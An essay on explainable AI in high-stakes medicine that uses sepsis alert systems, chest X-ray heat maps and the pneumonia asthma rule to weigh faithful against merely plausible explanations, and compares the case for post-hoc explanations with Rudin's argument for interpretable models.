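# Explainable AI in High-Stakes Medical Decisions: Ethics, Safety and the Risk of Misleading Explanations

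## How medical AI explains itself and how an explanation can mislead

Explainable AI in medicine consists of methods for showing clinicians and patients why a computer model gave a particular diagnosis, prediction or recommendation. Hospitals use such models in clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians information or advice about an individual patient. A model is a mathematical procedure, fitted to the records of past patients, that turns a new patient's data into an output such as a risk score. Many models are too complex for a person to follow, so developers attach an explanation, which may be a coloured image, a ranked list or a few sentences of text. An explanation can be convincing but wrong about how the model reached its output, and a doctor or patient who believes it may trust bad advice.

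### A sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection runs out of control and injures its own organs. Sepsis affects an estimated 48.9 million people a year worldwide and kills about 11 million. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs overlap with those of many other illnesses.

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. When a nurse opens her electronic chart, an alert warns that the patient is likely to develop sepsis and lists three reasons: temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate.

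In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe a real system of this kind, COMPOSER, which two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using in December 2022. Every hour, the model uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the risk passes a fixed threshold, the nurse sees an alert with the model's top reasons. She can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately. The three reasons in the imagined case are realistic, because in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) found all three among COMPOSER's top contributing factors.

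The nurse's decision is high-stakes because she has little time and a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A false alarm can lead to antibiotics the patient does not need. At its alert threshold, COMPOSER caught 80% of sepsis cases in earlier tests, but only about one in five alerts was correct.

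The system may nevertheless save lives. In the five months after its launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical projection from the earlier period. The comparison was not randomised, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

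### Black boxes, readable models and second-hand explanations

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated or because it is proprietary. COMPOSER is a neural network, a type of model that is usually a black box because it is too complicated. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) note in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that diagnostic models often contain millions of numerical weights. Inspecting them all would not help a doctor understand the model.

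Secrecy can make even a simple model a black box. A weighted sum, for example, is easy to understand only if you can see the weights. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model that was essentially a weighted sum of patient data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe the model as proprietary in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

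An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how each input changes the output. One example is qSOFA, a bedside score used in sepsis care. It uses breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and signals danger when at least two of the three are abnormal. A nurse can calculate the score in her head and see which finding would change the result.

Simpler models may be less accurate. In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) compared qSOFA, a simple clinical score, with a model built from many decision trees in 6,027 patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, qSOFA scored 0.67 at detecting sepsis and the larger model scored 0.82. However, several of the authors work for the company that makes the larger model, and other interpretable models could do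 better than qSOFA.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after the fact. Usually a second program studies a black box's inputs and outputs and estimates which inputs mattered. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the black box it describes and may not match how that model works.

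### What the user sees

A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on an image. On the 68-year-old's chest X-ray, it might show a red patch over the lower left lung, marking the area a method scored as most influential. *Unveiling the Algorithm* (Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of overlay on CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and on live video during keyhole surgery.

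Feature scores, or feature attributions, do the same for numbers in a patient's chart. The web calculator in *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* uses red for factors that push a patient's prediction towards sepsis and blue for those that push it away. Some displays also print how much each factor contributes. One intensive-care patient in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* had a predicted risk of death of 0.84, and the explanation attributed 0.31 of it to the ratio of two blood proteins.

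A third kind of display shows similar past cases. The nurse might see several earlier patients with comparable readings and what happened to them, then judge for herself how closely they resemble her current patient.

The newest form of explanation is the written rationale. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) describes systems in which a language model turns a table of feature scores into a narrative that a clinician can read in seconds. In other products, the language model that gives the answer also writes out the reasoning for it, which researchers call a chain of thought.

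### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the patient has a fever and a fast pulse, and the night staff have ordered an unusual number of blood tests for her. All of this is in her chart, and any of it might have affected the score.

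| What drove the risk score | What the screen lists | The explanation is |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and heart rate | Temperature and heart rate | Faithful and plausible |
| The number of blood tests ordered | The number of blood tests ordered | Faithful but implausible |
| The number of blood tests ordered | Temperature and heart rate | Unfaithful but plausible |
| Temperature and heart rate | A normal sodium level | Unfaithful and implausible |

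An implausible list at least gives the nurse a reason to question the alert. When the list is plausible but unfaithful, nothing on the screen looks wrong. She checks the temperature, finds that it is 39 °C, and becomes more confident in the alert without gaining any evidence for it. She has verified only that the patient has a fever, while the risk score came from the test orders, which may reflect nothing more than a cautious night shift. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale when it does not.

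Jacovi and Goldberg take the example of a judge who relies on a prediction about reoffending, and write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". They add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need an explanation.

Much of the evidence developers offer for their explanations shows that the explanations are plausible. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff rated whether explanations matched their own reasoning, and on average they agreed 96.9% of the time. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* treats the match between the model's top factors and established markers of sepsis as support for the model's clinical validity.

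Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 30 clinicians a sepsis tool with and without feature scores. The clinicians interpreted the scores correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and in all 240 they reported a better understanding of how the algorithm produced its result. This is good evidence that clinicians can read the scores and like them. The results don't show whether the scores accurately reflected how the model worked, or whether they would help anyone notice a wrong result.

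Faithfulness is harder to measure. Nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open problem because the test results vary with the task and the model. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since an explanation short enough to read must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

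Developers have reasons to favour plausibility over faithfulness, since it is easier to measure and pleases users. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes a bias towards plausibility in language models to how developers train them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in itself.

### Three failures that people confuse

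Sometimes an explanation misrepresents the model. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a program generated explanations for a model that predicts death in hospital. It calculated each factor's contribution by multiplying the patient's value by the model's weight, without first subtracting a typical value. Because everyone's blood sodium is a large number, the program listed sodium as raising the risk in almost every case, whatever the patient's level. The model was a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret, but the explanations were still wrong because a separate program generated them incorrectly.

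Kamalov found a less obvious version of this problem in models that predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, spinal fluid and other tests. Kamalov hid some test results from the models and filled the gaps in five ways. Depending on the method, the explanation scores gave between 12% and 23% of the credit for the predictions to tests whose results the model had never received. Some of the language models that turned these scores into prose then cited the missing tests as evidence.

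A different problem arises when an explanation accurately describes a bad model. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order only reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A screen that listed "antibiotics" as the reason would still be faithful to the model. Wong and colleagues name this predictor among the possible causes of the model's poor performance. Yet people can see this warning sign and approve of it. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* lists antibiotics among the top factors of another sepsis model and counts their link to the definition of sepsis in favour of the model's interpretability.

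The second version of Epic's sepsis model, in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, is better than the first. But when Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even if every reason listed on such an alert is true of the patient and did raise the score, the alert will usually be wrong. Lopes and colleagues argue more generally that a transparent model with poor validation is explainable without being trustworthy.

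Finally, a reader may draw the wrong conclusion even when the model and the explanation are both sound. Feature scores describe what influenced a prediction, but *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns that they do not establish that a factor causes sepsis. A nurse who sees "temperature" and gives a drug to reduce the fever may lower the next risk score without treating the infection. A radiologist may similarly take a red patch on a heat map of the lung to mean that the network detected pneumonia there, but Rudin points out that knowing which part of the image a network uses does not reveal what it does with that part.

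These failures need different tests. Researchers can check whether an explanation misrepresents the model by changing the model's inputs and watching the output. They have to compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients to find out whether the model itself is bad, and they can find misreadings only by studying the people who use the system.

### Following the alert or overruling it

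Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. A nurse shows this bias if she calls the doctor because an alert appeared, without looking at the patient. After enough false alarms, she may make the opposite error and dismiss a correct alert. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If one alert in five is correct, that means acting on one and dismissing four, and an explanation can help only if it gives her some way to tell them apart. Yet the explanations for all five could easily list temperature, white cell count and heart rate first. Hatherley and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations increased automation bias and another in which heat maps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

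An explanation can improve a user's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The case is artificial, but it shows why measuring users' performance cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful.

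There are four main views on how to respond to these problems. The first is that medicine owes clinicians and patients an explanation when AI shapes a serious decision. The second is that only models people can read directly should be allowed. The third is that careful testing should take priority over explanation, and the fourth is that approximate explanations are useful despite their flaws. Supporters of these views disagree about whether a post-hoc explanation can be faithful enough to act on, whether readable models lack accuracy that patients need, and whether explanations help people catch wrong advice or make them more willing to accept it.

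## The view that clinicians and patients are owed an explanation

A surgeon who proposes an operation must be able to say why the patient needs it, and the patient may refuse after hearing the reasons. Supporters of a duty to explain medical AI start from this practice. They argue that if a model recommends the operation and nobody can say why, the surgeon and patient have no reasons to consider when deciding whether to go ahead.

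### The moral case

Amann and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, examine clinical decision support from technological, legal, medical and patient perspectives. They conclude that medicine needs explainability, and they stress the importance of how health professionals and the software interact. The American Medical Association has since adopted a policy calling for explainable clinical AI.

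*Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports Bjerring and Busch's argument that a doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot understand why it reached its conclusion. She therefore cannot tell the patient why, and the patient cannot make an informed decision. Some writers infer that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis by AI and to ask for a human-only alternative.

In shared decision-making, doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that this practice presupposes that treatment decisions can be justified to the patient. A decision meets their standard only if it fits the patient's values and preferences and the patient can see that it does, so it is not enough for the doctor to choose the right treatment. The fit is hard to check when a black-box AI system gives no rationale.

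The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), defends a more general right, based on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how institutions reach decisions about them to pursue their own interests and contest mistakes. For instance, a patient refused a transplant could use an explanation to correct an error in his record or learn what would make him eligible. The argument applies better to decisions about scarce organs and beds than to a sepsis alert, where the patient and hospital want the same thing and there is no time for an appeal.

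### Value judgements inside a treatment ranking

The argument from shared decisions is strongest when a system ranks treatments, because a ranking depends on a view of what is worth having. An 82-year-old man with failing kidneys, for example, could start dialysis, which would take up three days of his week, or have his symptoms treated at home instead. If he can expect to live 30 months with dialysis and 18 months without it, a system that ranks by survival will put dialysis first.

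Health economists often multiply time by a quality weight, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state no better than death. If life at home has a weight of 0.8, the 18 months count as 14.4. If life on dialysis has a weight of 0.5, the 30 months count as 15, and dialysis still comes first. If the weight is only 0.45, dialysis scores 13.5 and the ranking reverses. The right weight for this man depends on how much he minds the machine and what he would do with the extra year, so a blood test can't determine it.

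A list of influential factors would not help him. It might accurately show that his age, kidney function and heart disease drove the recommendation, but leave out the weight that decided it. He needs to know what the ranking maximises and what he can expect from each option. The developer can usually state what the ranking maximises without explaining the model's internal workings. A system could also show the forecasts for each option separately and leave the ranking to the man and his doctor. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore deny that making the algorithm transparent solves the problem they describe.

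Some systems learn to recommend treatments by imitating doctors' past choices. Nobody sets how such a system weighs survival against comfort. The model learns this from the doctors' choices, and finding out what views those choices reflected requires studying how the model behaves. In these cases, the patient's claim to a say in the values does support a demand for some explanation of the model.

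In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) propose minimum standards for explanation that vary with the risks of the clinical situation. They argue that an explanation need not be exhaustive, as long as doctors and patients can understand what the model's output means for care.

### Krishnan's three problems

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes the widespread belief that machine learning has a black box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to something else. Krishnan identifies three problems that people hope interpretability will solve, concerning justification, antidiscrimination and reconciliation, and argues that people can solve them with other information.

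The justification problem is whether a clinician may accept a conclusion whose reasoning she cannot follow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses this example to argue that the justification for a treatment is evidence of benefit from clinical trials. The comparison is imperfect because an aspirin trial tests one treatment, whereas a model gives each patient a separate recommendation, and its performance at one hospital may not carry over to another. But a list of reasons for a recommendation does not show that the model is reliable for a particular patient or hospital either. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert needs to know how often such alerts are right on a ward like hers, and then she needs to examine the patient.

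Clinicians sometimes ask for this kind of information. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews with pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know what data it was trained on and whether it tended to be cautious or liberal in calling cancer. Developers can answer both questions even if the tool is a black box.

The antidiscrimination problem is whether a clinician can detect bias in a system whose workings she cannot inspect. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. An explanation of any single score would have listed past bills and diagnoses,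 which look like sensible reasons. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with illness across large groups of patients.

That supports Krishnan, at least where the groups are large. An audit needs records of which group each patient belongs to, and a hospital that sees thirty patients a year from some minority cannot reliably measure the model's error rate for them. An explanation might then give a useful clue, such as that a patient's postcode had a large effect on the prediction. But it could not rule out bias, because a model's predictions can depend on ethnicity through other data even when ethnicity is not an input.

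Reconciliation is the hardest of the three problems for Krishnan's reply. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has heart failure, but the system indicates sepsis. Overall accuracy does not settle who is right when they disagree, though it may seem natural for her to defer to whichever has the better record. For example, the system might correctly classify 90 of 100 patients as having sepsis or not, and the doctor 80 of the same 100. If they disagree about 10 patients, the system must be right about all 10, but if they disagree about 30, the system is right about 20 and the doctor about 10. The doctor may also know something about today's patient that is missing from the chart.

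More specific records can help with this. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Information about how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but a statement of its overall accuracy did not. Participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system, as one would expect from Krishnan's position.

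A doctor cannot learn from a model's performance record whether its score is independent of her own judgment. Suppose she orders antibiotics on a hunch and the sepsis score then rises. If the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, as the first Epic sepsis model did, the higher score is not independent evidence that she is right. A published list of the model's inputs would alert her to this problem, but only a faithful explanation of this particular score would show how much of the rise came from her order.

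### Explaining the model and justifying the treatment

The arguments so far do not distinguish an explanation of the model from a medical justification, and a doctor might give a patient either. An explanation of the model describes how it got from the patient's data to its output. A medical justification gives the facts and evidence that make a treatment right for the patient. For the 68-year-old woman in the emergency department, a faithful explanation might be that her score rose because staff had ordered many blood tests. The justification for antibiotics would be that her fever, her cough and the shadow on her X-ray suggest pneumonia, and that waiting is dangerous. The explanation of her score gives her no reason to take antibiotics, and the justification would hold even if the hospital had no AI.

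Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper, quotes a comparison that makes the same point. Someone who asks a person why she gave an answer does not want to hear how her neurons fired. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, add that whether an explanation is good depends on what the listener wants explained and why. An engineer looking for a fault wants an account of the model, which is mostly not what a patient deciding about dialysis wants.

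The arguments from consent and shared decisions therefore support giving patients a medical justification and a plain statement of what the system is designed to achieve. Bjerring and Busch infer that patients cannot decide because their doctors cannot explain the model. That inference fails whenever the doctor has good reasons of her own for the treatment. Their argument is stronger when the model's output is the only reason. A model might, for example, detect signs of future heart failure in a heart tracing that looks normal to every cardiologist. The doctor could then offer only the model's results in testing, and the patient would have to decide whether a good record is reason enough for treatment.

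Policy writers have taken up the distinction. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a paper on Singapore, proposes letting evaluators judge a tool by its justifiability when nobody can explain how it works. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a law review note, proposes that doctors tell patients when AI played a meaningful part in a judgement, but does not call for technical explainability.

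A medical justification can also mislead. If a second program justifies whatever the first one recommends, it will justify bad recommendations too, and some of those justifications will be persuasive. A doctor is better placed to catch errors in a claim about the patient's lungs than in one about a neural network, which she usually cannot check. But she would lose some good advice if she rejected every recommendation that lacked a satisfying medical justification. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribe lithium to stabilise mood even though how it works is still poorly understood.

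Vredenburgh's argument is different, because a person who wants to contest a decision has to know what produced it. If a hospital ranks a man low for a transplant because his record contains the wrong blood group, a well-written medical justification for the ranking could hide the mistake, so he needs a faithful account of what the system used. He and the doctor who wonders whether a score merely reflects her own suspicion have the best claim to an explanation of the model itself.

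### What clinicians and patients say they want

Most clinicians surveyed on the question say that AI should explain itself. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% agreed it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, including 64% who agreed strongly. They preferred a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report. However, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the mistakes, but it shows that a preference for explanations is weak evidence that they are safe.

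Explanations also have a strong effect on trust. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate written descriptions of 16 imagined AI systems, which varied in features such as accuracy, explainability and whether colleagues agreed with the system. Explainability had an estimated effect on trust of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy. A familiar interface had the largest effect, at 0.71. Because the systems were imagined, clinicians who had seen a real one fail might give accuracy more weight. Still, the result suggests that a company could gain more trust by adding an explanation than by improving its model. Ordish and colleagues call it "pernicious" to seek trust without trustworthiness.

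For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them alerts from a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with reasons generated by two methods. For one patient, one method's top reason matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's reasons did. The participants were largely untroubled by such conflicts as long as the alert was right. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and 12 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient. Several thought explanations matter most in complex cases or for junior staff.

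However, every prediction in those scenarios was correct. The interviews show that clinicians will tolerate a poor explanation of a correct alert, but not how they would respond to a convincing explanation of an incorrect one, which is the more dangerous case.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Most preferred a chart of feature scores because it was easy to take in. They also valued a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes in the patient's data would change the prediction, because it seemed to suggest what action to take. Haas and colleagues caution against inferring treatment steps directly from it. The participants found the third explanation, a short rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction,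 too superficial. The interviews measured satisfaction and perceived usefulness but did not test whether the explanations accurately reflected how the model made its prediction.

In the Netherlands, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians, again, wanted to know how to use an output in their own work. Much of what clinicians call explanation thus seems closer to a medical justification than to an account of how the model works.

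Zhu (2026) notes that few studies have examined what patients want to be told about AI devices. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a scenario study that compared physicians with patient proxies, people who stand in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Because the proxies were imagining an illness, their preferences may differ from those of people who are ill. Patients' preferences about explanations still matter morally, because respect for patients depends partly on what they want to know.

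Unlike most of these studies, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) examined whether people would give up accuracy for an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues convened two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who deliberated for five days. The jurors chose among three AI systems that offered different combinations of accuracy and explainability, in two medical scenarios and two from outside medicine. They favoured accuracy in the medical scenarios but valued explainability at least as much in the others. The jurors had time to learn and argue, so their votes deserve more weight than quick survey answers. But the organisers had built the trade-off into the question, and a juror who gave up explanation for accuracy might have chosen differently if a readable model could offer both.

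## The view that only directly readable models should be used

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that patients usually have to choose between accuracy and explanation. She argues that developers should stop attaching explanations to black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead, because a separate explanation is always wrong in some cases and an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.

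### From "not identical" to "not trustworthy"

Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must misdescribe it for some patients. An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would equal the black box, so the hospital could use the explanation alone. If an explanation agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor does not know which one. Rudin concludes that the doctor cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

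The first inference holds for explanations of a whole model but not for explanations of a single result. Suppose a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, has 500 branches. One patient may reach her result after four questions. Those questions and her answers fully explain the result, even though they leave out most of the tree. Rudin herself notes that a large logical model can have small explanations.

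Occasional errors are also not enough, on their own, to make an explanation method untrustworthy. Doctors use many tests that are wrong one time in ten, because they know the error rate and can follow up. If the explanation comes from a second model that imitates the first, software can compare the two outputs for each patient and withhold the explanation when they differ. A doctor may have other reasons to trust a black-box model, such as its record in testing.

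Rudin's stronger argument is that a second model can reproduce a black box's outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so their model could use race even if COMPAS did not. In the same way, a second program might reproduce a sepsis score from patients' temperatures when the black box had used the number of blood tests. Comparing the outputs would never reveal the difference. Rudin therefore proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions".

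This argument shows that matching outputs are not evidence of faithfulness, but some post-hoc explanations may still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues defend such explanations by pointing out that people also rely on human experts, whose stated reasons often differ from how they reached their judgments.

With a readable model, a doctor who wonders whether her own antibiotic order raised a patient's sepsis score can look up exactly how much the order added. Models with few inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment tool, needs more than 130 entries per person, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, nearly three in four forms will contain an error.

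### How an additive model works

A model is readable because its developers restrict its form. One method that Rudin describes searches for a short list of if-then rules by minimising this sum:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only when that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

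A generalized additive model allows more detail. For a risk of death p, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from past patients. The number β₀ sets the baseline. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because the model only adds the contributions, a doctor can see from a graph of each curve how that fact affects the score.

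*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted a model of this kind to the records of pneumonia patients. The baseline score was about −2.2, equivalent to a 10% risk of death. A temperature above 41.5 °C added about 1 point, an age of 86 added 0.35, and an age under 50 subtracted 0.27. If all other contributions cancel out, an 86-year-old with that fever scores −0.85, a 30% risk, and a 40-year-old with the same fever scores −1.47, a 19% risk. The model calculates the risk from these contributions, so no second program has to estimate them.

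Because some facts matter only in combination, Caruana and colleagues added a few terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which depends on two facts and can be shown as a coloured grid. One of these terms showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model from Microsoft Research that many recent medical studies use.

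### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one set of records, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

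The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

If a model that had learned that asthma lowers risk had guided admissions, a woman with asthma and pneumonia would have received a low risk score because earlier patients like her had been in intensive care. The hospital might then have sent her home without the care that had lowered those patients' risk. Caruana (2017) warns that using the neural network for admissions could have hurt such patients, and the researchers never used it that way. They reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew ways to correct that pattern, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the network contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma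 lowers risk, but they could correct the mistake by changing one weight.

The 2015 model, fitted to data on 14,199 patients from the same project, again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rules had missed the chest pain pattern, and the neural network had probably learned it without anyone knowing.

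An accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so the model was correct to predict a low risk of death for them. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide what care patients get. A clinical trial might have revealed the error, but it would have done so by harming the asthma patients in it.

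Spotting the error required knowing that asthma is dangerous, as well as reading the model. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar pattern cannot tell from the curve whether it is a new medical finding or a result of how past patients were treated. Correcting the model also takes judgement. Setting asthma's contribution to zero treats patients with asthma as average, although Caruana and colleagues think their risk without hospital care is much higher. The records can't show how much higher if nearly all of them were in hospital.

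The case also does not prove that hospitals should use only readable models. The researchers used one model to find a flaw in their data and inferred that another model had the same flaw. A hospital could likewise fit an additive model to its records as a check and then use a black box. Rudin concedes a similar point about a network that read chest X-rays and relied partly on the word "portable" printed on the images. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this.

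### The accuracy cost for charts and tables

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or blood pressure. One of her reasons is that many different models usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well. The larger this set of good models, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. That makes an accurate readable model likely but does not guarantee one for any particular task.

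She also cites her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the underlying data improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

Medical comparisons mostly support her. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* compared an explainable boosting machine with a black box at predicting which emergency patients would be admitted. *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights* made a similar comparison for mental health around childbirth in an Aboriginal population. The table lists their scores beside the two from Caruana and colleagues.

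| Prediction | Additive model | Best black box in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Mental health around childbirth | 0.821 | 0.795 |

The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not. In the emergency department, the black box would rank about four more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. That gap was statistically significant, but a hospital might reasonably accept it to get a model it can inspect and correct. Leaving neural networks out of the pneumonia comparison makes the additive model look somewhat better than it should. The network from the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same records, so it would score about the same as the additive model.

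Simpler models did worse, with logistic regression scoring only 0.742 on emergency admissions. Rudin counts logistic regression among the simple methods that often match complex ones, but *Explainability in action* notes that combinations of decision trees have repeatedly beaten linear models on small and medium-sized tables of healthcare data. A fair test of Rudin's view therefore needs a good readable model.

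Some tabular datasets may be too complex for any additive model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that these models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs. Outcomes in genetics may depend on such interactions. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that readable models cannot adequately capture many real problems, and cites the argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best outcomes on average.

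### The accuracy cost for images

An additive model of a mammogram would have a curve for each pixel, and nobody could learn anything from a single pixel's curve. Developers instead use a deep neural network to process the image and restrict the last steps to a form that people can follow. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this moderate interpretability by design, as opposed to the strong interpretability of regression models and decision trees.

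A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images that it has learned to treat as typical. Its score for a diagnosis is a weighted sum of the similarities:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the similarity to the first prototype and w₁ is its weight. A radiologist might see that the edge of a lump resembles the spiky edge of an earlier cancer, and how much that resemblance added to the score. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from, although her example is identifying birds.

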